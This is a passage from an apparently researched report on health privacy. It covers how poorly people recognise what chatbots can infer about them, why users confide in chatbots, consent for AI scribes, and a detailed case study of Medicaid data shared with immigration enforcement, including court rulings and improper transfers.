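In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested 240 adults in the United States, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. They used 32 short invented comments, each meant to let a model infer one of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues tested, such as age, location or occupation.

Each participant read four comments and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a model was to infer each attribute. An answer was correct if the participant chose "likely" or "very likely" for the right attribute. Someone answering at random would pick one of those two options 40% of the time.

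The participants were right 48% of the time. Only 8% spotted the attribute in all four comments, and 14% missed it in all four. More than 60% recognised when a comment revealed location or relationship status, but only 21% did so for occupation. In one comment, the writer said that turning 30 had been fine and that people now showed more respect when the writer drove them around, from which the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

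Participants often chose age when the intended answer was occupation. That seems reasonable for the taxi driver's comment, which mentions turning 30. But the low score for occupation is still a real failure, because participants could choose as many attributes as they liked.

The reason they did so badly is less clear. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that many people think of a chatbot as a search engine or a database. Someone who thinks this way would look for facts stated in the text and miss what can be inferred from it. Daily use would not correct the mistake, because chatbots rarely show users what they have inferred.

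Participants knew the test was about privacy and had seen a worked example, which made it easier than real life. But the comments were about strangers, which made it harder, since Tomás might more easily spot a clue about himself. The eight attributes did not include health or legal status.

### Rewriting a text to hide a fact

The researchers then told the participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. When ChatGPT was given the same information, 50% of its rewrites worked.

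Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in prompts, did worse. Among the comments in which it found something to change, it succeeded with 24% when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. It found nothing to change in 22% of all the comments, and counting those as failures lowers its success rates to about 19% and 9%. These results were to be expected, because Rescriber's makers designed it to remove stated details, but a user who sees no warning may conclude that a message is safe.

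People often changed the wrong words when trying to hide personal details. For example, one comment said that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the writer's education by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", but another deleted "career-wise" and left "MBA" in.

The table shows how often participants used each approach and how often it worked. The examples apply the same approaches to a sentence from Tomás's Reddit comment, "They were out of my pens again anyway."

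| Approach | Example | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "The pharmacy had run out of my pens again" | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | (sentence removed) | 33% | 63% |
| Making it more general | "They were out of my prescription again" | 19% | 67% |
| Making it ambiguous | "They were out of something again" | 11% | 71% |
| Adding a false clue | "They were out of my allergy spray again" | 10% | 58% |

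The researchers selected these 124 rewrites so that roughly half were successes, which makes the success rates higher than they would be for all the rewrites. The comparison between approaches is still useful, although the figure for ambiguity comes from only 14 rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most popular approach but the least effective, since a paraphrase usually keeps the clue.

These results are discouraging for privacy warnings, because most participants failed to hide a fact even though they knew exactly which one to hide. A chatbot warning such as "this message may reveal a health condition" would give Tomás less help than the participants had. He could ask ChatGPT to rewrite his comment before he posted it, but then OpenAI would have the original.

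### More private than a person

People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to tell anyone they know. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for emotional support. Some also kept a diary for four weeks, joined a focus group or gave a second interview. Participants had told chatbots about diagnoses, trauma and money problems. "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot," one said. The same person realised that anyone who logged in to the account could find "all of my deepest fears and insecurities".

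The law protects these chats much less than a session with a therapist, but users are partly right to feel that the chats are private. Using a chatbot keeps a secret from friends, relatives and colleagues, who are often the people a user most wants to keep it from, but protects it much less well from companies, courts and governments. When Tomás asks ChatGPT about insulin instead of asking a workmate, he avoids gossip at the plant but creates a record on OpenAI's servers.

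Some users understand this risk well. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. The participants considered chatbots riskier for privacy than search engines, period-tracking apps or doctors. Most shared personal details anyway because the answers were useful, but they were much more careful about abortion. Half the participants lived in states that ban abortion, where fear of prosecution was more common.

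Participants knew much less about what happens to the data. Some thought they could delete it by closing the browser. One trusted "the Google ChatGPT", although Google doesn't own it. Kaleva and colleagues also cite 21 earlier interviews about mental health, in which people often assumed that HIPAA covered their chats.

Privacy concerns can also deter people from using chatbots. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to an online survey with open-ended questions from 73 people in 17 countries, 60 of them LGBTQ+. Some wanted a private confidant, while others worried about what companies would do with their data. Some LGBTQ+ respondents expected a chatbot to be less prejudiced than the people around them, but across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to have used one. This difference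 is uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people.

A chatbot could translate a doctor's instructions for patients who speak little English, or help them prepare for an appointment. In *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) showed six illustrated stories about such tools to 14 patient navigators, who help Spanish-speaking patients deal with the US health system. The navigators said patients might trust AI less if they had to disclose sensitive information, had low literacy or lacked reliable access to technology. Huang and colleagues add that recent US legal actions and policies have worsened existing privacy fears.

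The researchers interviewed navigators instead of patients, partly because patients might not want to share sensitive information with an outsider. This was considerate, but it means the study contains no patient's own account. The stories were also imaginary, so the navigators were predicting how patients would react.

All four studies are small, and three recruited people who already used chatbots or worked with patients. They are good evidence of why people confide or hold back, but not of how common each reason is.

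### Worried, but sharing anyway

Representative surveys can measure how common these attitudes are. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Kikuchi and colleagues asked people who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Of these users, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

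In an early 2026 KFF poll, 77% of US adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded medical information, such as test results. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were also concerned about its privacy.

People who are sincerely worried about privacy may still upload a blood test because they can't afford a doctor's appointment. The cost of seeing a doctor was a major reason for using AI for 19% of AI health users, and for 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Some people may also overstate their concern about privacy, since only a quarter of those who had uploaded information were "very concerned".

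People tend to be more cautious when the questions are hypothetical. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which people were less willing to use AI for health care if it needed their personal data. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical information to hospitals and has an interest in how patients see rival AI tools.

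Even KFF's 41% figure relies on what people remember doing, and someone who typed "my sugar was 240 this morning" may not think of it as uploading medical information. Zaman and Hoque's analysis of donated ChatGPT conversations comes closer to measuring behaviour. It found personal health information in about one in five conversations.

### Avoiding clinics and benefits

The clinic itself can seem dangerous to immigrants. In autumn 2025, KFF and *The New York Times* surveyed immigrant adults (KFF, 2025). KFF classed people as "likely undocumented" if they said they were not citizens and had neither a green card nor a valid work or student visa. Tomás would be in this group.

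| What people told KFF | All immigrant adults | Likely undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that health providers will share patients' information with immigration enforcement | 51% | 78% |
| They or a relative have avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration concerns | 14% | 48% |
| Avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care in the past year, so as not to draw attention to immigration status | 12% | 46% |
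| Stopped taking part in such a programme since January 2025 for the same reason | 11% | 42% |

The share of likely undocumented immigrants who said they avoided applying for help rose from 27% in 2023 to 46% in 2025. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that fear was still leading some families to avoid care and drop coverage in October 2026, including for children who are US citizens.

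However, immigrant adults who had skipped or postponed care in the past year cited cost or lack of insurance (63%) more often than immigration concerns (19%). Those citing immigration concerns were 5% of all immigrant adults, compared with the 14% in the table, which also counts people whose relatives avoided care.

Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, had opened full coverage to low-income undocumented adults. *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, from UCLA LPPI, a Latino policy institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, used enrolment records to track the people covered by this expansion, most of them undocumented. Their number grew to nearly 1.45 million in the first half of 2025. From June, immigration arrests in the state rose to more than three times their earlier monthly average. By December, enrolment in this group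 had fallen by about 70,000, or 4.8%.

The researchers divided the fall into three parts:

- Enrolment among other adults on Medi-Cal fell by 2.3%. The same rate would account for 33,400 of the people lost from the expansion group.
- Arrests could account for up to 13,700 more.
- The remaining 22,900, about a third of the total, are the possible "chilling effect", meaning eligible people who stayed away out of fear.

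UCLA LPPI notes that this does not prove fear was the cause. The California governor's May 2025 proposal to freeze coverage for undocumented adults may also have discouraged people from enrolling. Even if fear was the cause, the records do not show how much of it was fear of a shared database, which is the only part related to data protection, and how much was fear of meeting an officer on the way to the clinic.

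The fall is also far smaller than the survey answers might suggest. If 42% of the people in the expansion group had dropped out, Medi-Cal would have lost about 600,000 of them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because KFF surveyed the whole country and included food and housing programmes. Enrolment totals also miss some departures, because people return or new enrollees replace them. Still, the gap is much too wide to treat KFF's 42% as the share who gave up health coverage. Enrolment figures can also understate how many people avoid care, because a patient can keep Medi-Cal and never see a doctor.

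Hospital data can mislead too. Dallas Observer's *Fearing ICE, Undocumented Immigrants Are Avoiding Medical Care* notes that Texas figures on undocumented patients could simply reflect fewer people choosing to answer questions about their immigration status. In that case, patients would still be getting care but withholding their status because they consider it dangerous to disclose.

UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Avoiding public safety net programs because of immigration concerns* (2026) found higher rates of delayed care, food insecurity and housing insecurity among Californians who had avoided public programmes. Avoiding the programmes probably made some of these problems worse, but people in unstable housing may already have had more to fear from the authorities.

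Dropping out of Medicaid may not protect someone whose details the government already has. In WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*, Massachusetts health lawyer Andrew Cohen says that staying enrolled "may be no additional risk" for people already in the system, though he warns that this isn't true for everybody.

### Recording the doctor's appointment

Patients face a question about consent when a doctor uses an AI scribe, software that records the appointment and drafts the medical note. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) reports a 2024 trial with 18 clinicians and 103 patients at a large urban medical centre. About 75% of the patients were comfortable or very comfortable with the software, and this rose to about 82% when they received basic information about it, a difference of about seven people in a group of this size.

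The patients were more likely to hold back when talking about mental health, sexual health or illegal activity. This harm would not show up in a simple count of who agreed to be recorded. Tomás might agree to be polite, then not mention that he has been skipping insulin because he is worried about his visa. His doctor would get a tidy note without the most important fact.

TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening*, also about an early rollout at an academic medical centre, says patients could see why the software was useful but wanted clarity when giving consent. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California doctors, offers a script for requesting consent. The doctor explains that the software will record the conversation and draft a note, which the doctor will check. The doctor tells patients who prefer not to be recorded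 that this is "fine and will not affect your care today".

The script lets a patient refuse and still see the doctor, which is the most important thing to get right. Patients also decide at the moment of recording, about one use that is easy to picture. The script's weakness is its promise that the recording "is not used for your care beyond documentation", which leaves open whether the software company may use it for something other than care, such as improving its product. Patients also have to agree before they know what will come up. If Tomás mentions his expired visa halfway through the appointment, he may need a way to pause the recording or delete that part.

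### Should privacy law rely on consent?

Critics of consent usually begin by pointing out that users accept terms without reading them. Shorter terms would help, but they would not solve the problem of inference, because a company cannot list everything its model might infer from years of chats. Wang's participants had only short texts and eight attributes to consider, and they still did badly.

Users also consent too early. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed began using chatbots for work, study or planning and gradually moved on to personal matters, often without noticing. They had accepted the terms to get help with a task, long before they typed anything about a diagnosis.

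Many also had no good alternative. One participant could not pay $200 for therapy. Another assumed that the company would use the data anyway and decided to "use it for my advantage". Vecchione and colleagues call this a constrained choice and argue that continued use should not be taken as a sign of trust. Their argument is persuasive for people with no other source of help, but weaker for those who could see a doctor and prefer the chatbot because it is quicker. KFF found that speed was the most common major reason for using chatbots.

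Consent also fails to protect people whose information is shared by someone else. Tomás can agree to let ChatGPT store his family's medical history even though his sister has not. Even people who decide carefully can rely on a policy that later changes. According to KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families’ Fears*, state and federal websites had told people that Medicaid agencies would use their information only to run the programme, not for immigration enforcement. The federal government then changed the policy.

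The best argument for consent is that without it, somebody else would decide for Tomás. A rule that kept health information out of chatbots would protect him from some harms, but he also couldn't ask one at six in the morning, when his clinic is closed, what his new insulin dose means. The people most likely to lose from such a rule are those who can't afford a doctor. Ten of the 18 people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed had made health decisions using a chatbot's answers, such as booking an appointment or changing their diet.

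People can also make sensible distinctions when they understand the danger. Kaleva's participants shared details about menstrual cramps but held back about abortion. They knew which topic could lead to prosecution, even though they were confused about how deletion works. This suggests that consent works better when people are asked about a particular fact and who might see it than when they are asked about data processing in general.

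Kaleva and colleagues recommend that chatbots ask for explicit consent when a conversation turns sensitive, remind users of their privacy settings and gently discourage oversharing. A chatbot could also show users an inference before saving it. If ChatGPT asked Tomás "Should I remember that you have diabetes?", he would not have to foresee the inference, and he could correct it if he had been asking on behalf of a neighbour.

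There is little evidence yet on whether such designs improve understanding. The information about AI scribes made patients more comfortable, but a reassuring, incomplete explanation could do that without improving their understanding. In Wang's pilot study, some participants said they understood the task only after working through the first set of questions, and the researchers then added a practice round with example answers. This is a small hint that a worked example may teach people more about inference than a paragraph of warnings, but nobody compared the two.

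A chatbot that asked for consent at every health question would soon train Tomás to press "yes" without reading, as people do with cookie banners. It makes more sense to ask only before steps with lasting consequences, such as storing a diagnosis or passing it to another company. Consent is a reasonable safeguard for those steps if he can refuse and still get his answer. It cannot justify inferences that he never sees or that concern his sister, so the law has to limit those regardless of what he has agreed to.

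## Case study: Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Immigrants' fear that health programmes will pass their details to immigration officers has some basis. In June 2025, the US government began sharing such details from Medicaid. A federal judge later let officers have the addresses of some people living in the country unlawfully, but barred them from health records and from the data of lawful residents. The government has since admitted to three transfers that went beyond what his order allowed. The known transfers involved ordinary data files, with no hacked databases or inferred diagnoses. One file reached a private company through a Microsoft Teams chat.

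### A promise and its reversal

States run Medicaid jointly with the federal government and report patient data to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). For years, CMS told applicants on its website, "We won't use any immigration status you share with us for immigration enforcement purposes." Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), also had a policy, dating from 2013 or earlier, against using the data.

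CMS began sharing Medicaid data with ICE in June 2025 without telling the states or patients. On 9 July, the two agencies signed an agreement giving ICE access to a database with the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The agreement let selected ICE employees search the database directly for renewable two-month periods, as KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains. It did not limit them to non-citizens' records. The text became public only in January 2026, after it emerged in a lawsuit.

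The database also contains claims, the bills for each patient's treatment. Undocumented immigrants can't get full federal Medicaid, but the programme pays hospitals for treating some of them in emergencies. If Tomás once went to an emergency room with dangerously high blood sugar and Medicaid paid, the database probably contains his address and the reason for his visit.

### Why the judge allowed some sharing

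A group of states led by California sued on 1 July 2025, and the group numbered 22 by December. Judge Vince Chhabria first ruled in August, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in DHS getting data from other agencies for immigration enforcement. But US agencies must give reasons when they reverse a policy that people have relied on, and he found no sign that these agencies had considered the damage to Medicaid or the option of sharing only addresses. He blocked the sharing and use of the states' data until the agencies completed a proper decision-making process.

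In November, ICE and CMS published their reasons, relying mainly on the immigration statute that entitles DHS to other agencies' information on the "identity and location of aliens". ICE also argued that reliance on the old promise by people in the country unlawfully deserved "little to no weight", and that its need for up-to-date addresses outweighed their interest.

The states replied that a right to request data does not give CMS the power to hand it over. They also argued that the agencies had ignored limits in the Privacy Act, HIPAA and the Social Security Act.

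On 29 December, in a second order with the same title (2025), the judge mostly accepted the government's case on basic contact details. He reasoned that Congress's grant of access would be meaningless if CMS could refuse, and that the privacy laws have exceptions for law enforcement or for disclosures that federal law provides for. He wrote that the agencies' documents were "hardly masterpieces", but that courts give agencies a lot of leeway on such decisions.

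He blocked everything else because the policies were "totally unclear". The government could not give him a consistent answer on whether ICE might obtain data about citizens. He also could not rule out that the policies allowed ICE to get medical information, and he found it hard to imagine a legitimate purpose for which ICE would need it.

| | July 2025 agreement | December 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
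| Whose data | No stated limit to non-citizens | Only people "not lawfully residing" in the country |
| Address, phone number, birth date, Medicaid number | Yes | Yes |
| Social Security number, sex, race and ethnicity | Yes | No |
| Bank details, email and internet addresses | Yes | No |
| Health records | Access to a database that contains them | No |

The order also lets CMS share people's citizenship and immigration status. If CMS cannot separate the permitted data from protected data, it must withhold both. These limits apply only to data from the 22 states, so the agencies could go ahead with their plans in the other 28.

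### Three transfers that broke the order

CMS sent ICE a file covering millions of people on 7 January 2026, nine days after the ruling, according to a letter from five Democratic senators that draws on court filings (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). In the letter's account, ICE had supplied a list of people, and CMS removed those its records showed to be citizens and sent data on the rest. But many non-citizens live in the United States lawfully, and their data was in the file too.

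CMS may have had no reliable way to identify undocumented immigrants. According to KFF, the version of the database available to researchers has no field that identifies them. The closest is a category for people eligible only for emergency care, which also includes green card holders in their first five years and some other lawful residents. An official who inferred unlawful status from this category would be wrong about many people. Such errors will probably become more common, because a 2025 law excludes more lawful immigrants, including refugees, from full Medicaid starting in October 2026.

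On 9 January, ICE asked for the records of refugees in Minnesota. Ten days later, CMS sent data on 5,948 of them. Refugees enter the United States lawfully, and CMS's records listed about 50 of the 5,948 as US citizens or nationals.

The states did not know this at first, and for two months they asked the government to confirm that it was leaving lawful residents alone. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the replies. In one, the government's lawyers wrote that having a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was in the country legally, and in another that ICE was still working out the "edge cases" in a large and complex data set. The states asked the judge to enforce his order on 26 March, and two weeks later the government conceded that both transfers had gone beyond what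 the order allowed.

At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). The judge warned the government's lawyers that it would lose the use of the data if it could not be "sufficiently careful" with it. In late May he ordered a pause himself. According to *Administration Update* (Kozminski, 2026), the order barred HHS from sharing any of these states' Medicaid data with DHS, and barred DHS from using the data it already had for immigration enforcement, until he clarified his December order.

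On 9 June, during the pause, CMS sent ICE the January file again. The government said CMS did this by mistake while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit.

### Deleted files and a Teams chat

Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, told the court that staff had deleted the June file and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, he reported that a broader search had found that half a dozen users still had the January file, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). He knew of no other copies, but said it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found every version.

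On 16 July, the states disclosed that ICE had also given the January data to Palantir, a data analytics company that works for the agency. When the states asked how the government had made sure its contractors no longer had the data, it answered that ICE had shared the file in a Teams chat and that the file had since been deleted from the chat. That answer didn't cover any saved copies. The government also turned over a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told reporters that the data had been "purged pursuant to government instruction", and that its employees use customers' data only to help integrate and analyse it.

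The government has consistently denied using the January file for enforcement. In February and March, its lawyers said that ICE had not loaded the data into any enforcement database. Its April filing acknowledged that ICE had begun converting the file into a format those databases could use. These statements are compatible, since ICE could have stopped before loading the data. But the assurances about databases did not cover copies on employees' computers or at a contractor, where some of the data turned out to be.

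Nobody has published evidence that the file led to an arrest. The evidence that it did not consists mostly of government statements, from an agency that had lost track of its copies. The senators asked for an independent review by the DHS inspector general. They also asked whether ICE had deleted any records or leads it had created from the data, because an address copied into another file remains there after the original spreadsheet is deleted.

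### What ELITE does

A Palantir app called ELITE shows ICE agents the addresses of non-citizens who may be subject to deportation. 404 Media, which obtained a user guide, reported in January 2026 that the app puts potential targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. The guide listed HHS as one of the app's data sources.

ELITE may therefore contain some Medicaid addresses that ICE obtained lawfully, such as those from states outside the lawsuit. This doesn't show that the January file was added to it. ICE gave that file to Palantir, which operates the app, but Palantir also does other work for ICE, and the government denies using the data.

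It is also unclear how much ELITE relies on AI. Showing addresses on a map doesn't require AI, and the address score could come from either a machine learning model or a simple rule, such as trusting the most recent record. Neither NHPR nor 404 Media specifies which. Either way, the score is an inference about where someone lives, and a wrong one could send agents to a family that has since moved in. Medicaid data may be a poor source of current addresses. The version researchers receive is almost two years old, although CMS probably has more recent data.

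### Who counts as lawfully resident

The parties still disagree about whose data the December order protects. The states want it to cover everyone with permission to live or work in the country, and people who have applied for asylum or a green card. The government has asked the judge to let ICE receive data on a much wider group, potentially every immigrant without permanent status.

On 3 September 2026, the judge ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about giving ICE data on people with Temporary Protected Status, which covers nationals of some countries in crisis, or on those in DACA, a programme for people brought to the country as children. "They are here lawfully," he said. He did not settle that question, and Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits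 On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the scope of the injunction.

Tomás's visa has expired, so the September ruling doesn't protect him. If he has applied for asylum or a green card, the states would count him as lawfully present, but the government might not. He can't tell from the order whether CMS may give ICE his address.

### Which details ICE needed

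The judge concluded in August 2025 that ICE mainly wanted current addresses. To find someone it already has a file on, ICE needs an address and perhaps a birth date, to distinguish people with the same name. Bank details or an internet address could also help locate a person, but the agencies never explained why the basic details would not be enough. A person's race or medical history seems less likely to help.

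Limiting the number of people matters even more than limiting the fields. In March, the government's lawyers said that ICE could filter the Medicaid data down to people with a final removal order, who have exhausted their appeals within the immigration system. The states also accept that someone's lawful presence can end once the authorities have made a final decision in their case. So ICE could have first filtered its own list for people with final orders and asked CMS for only their addresses. Instead, it received data on millions of people and proposed to filter it afterwards, when staff could already copy the file.

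With this approach, ICE would miss people who are in the country unlawfully but have no final removal order. The December order allows ICE to have their addresses, but if CMS cannot tell them apart from lawful residents, it cannot send their data without violating that order.

An address also reveals where the rest of a household lives. According to the senators' letter, 5.9 million US citizen children live with at least one non-citizen relative. If one of these children is on Medicaid, the child's record contains the relative's address, even if the relative has never applied for any benefits. This is a good reason for the judge's rule that CMS must withhold data it cannot separate.

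### What patients had agreed to

Patients gave CMS their details to get health cover, and nobody asked them to consent to ICE using them. The lack of consent did not affect the legal outcome, because the government relied on a statute that does not require consent. The promise on the CMS website was weak for the same reason. In August 2025, the judge noted in passing that CMS might never have been able to keep such a policy if DHS objected.

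Purpose limitation delayed the sharing but did not prevent it. The states won protection in August because the agencies had not explained their change of policy, and lost much of it once the agencies did. The government can fairly argue that enforcing immigration law is a legitimate aim, as the judge accepted, and that Congress chose to give DHS access. But Congress can't have expected applicants to know about that access when the government was telling them the opposite on a federal website.

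Even people who applied after the policy changed could not make an informed choice. The Minnesota Department of Human Services told its members what the December order allowed, but said the federal government had not explained how it would carry it out. In an April 2026 complaint against DHS and CMS, the National Health Law Program (2026), a legal advocacy group, alleged that the agencies had still not fully disclosed what ICE had received or would receive.

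### Tax files, aid records and a homeless shelter

Medicaid is one of several programmes whose data the government has sought for immigration enforcement. In April 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, agreed to let ICE request taxpayers' records, after telling immigrants for decades that it would not share them for this purpose. An executive order of February 2026 required the Justice Department to open its criminal history records to DHS. These records can include charges like Tomás's.

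Tax records have stronger legal protection than Medicaid records because a federal statute makes them confidential and sets detailed conditions for each exception. In November 2025, a judge in Washington found that the IRS had probably broken that law by giving ICE tens of thousands of addresses, and blocked further sharing under the policy while the case continued. Chhabria could consider only whether the Medicaid agencies had authority to share the data and had explained their decision, while the Washington judge could also check whether each disclosure met the statute's conditions.

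Courts have reached different results on other records. A New York federal judge refused to stop HHS from sharing aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The nonprofits that sued had argued that the plan had "no statutory authority whatsoever", according to Law360's *Nonprofits Urge Court To Block HHS From Sharing Aid Data*. The nonprofits lost because they had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. The states in the Medicaid case had shown it with statements from Medicaid officials and health care providers about patients dropping out and hospitals losing money. A single patient who is afraid to see a doctor would find such harm much harder to prove.

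A local government may also have to share data against its wishes. In November 2026, a judge ruled that New York City must comply with a federal subpoena for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter, as Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026) reports. In June 2026, by contrast, a judge temporarily stopped the state of Tennessee from giving immigration authorities information about hundreds of sick and disabled immigrant children in a health programme, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now* (2026).

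### Would a legal firewall have helped?

A firewall is a law that forbids a public service from giving its users' details to immigration enforcement. Germany's exemption of schools from its reporting duty is an example. Medicaid had only a policy, which officials could reverse without a vote in Congress. A firewall would have removed the government's main legal argument, so the 2025 agreement would probably have been unlawful from the start.

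The Medicaid case didn't test a firewall, so it can't show how well firewalls work in countries that have them. It also can't show how often public services elsewhere pass on data. The details came out because 22 states had the money to sue and the right to demand documents. A transfer in a country or state where nobody sues might never become public.

The three transfers give some reason to doubt that a legal ban is enough by itself. A court order already prohibited them, and the government described the last one as an accident. A firewall would be more reliable if the health agency's systems also prevented staff from exporting records to immigration officers, which would make a mistake like the one in June much harder to make.
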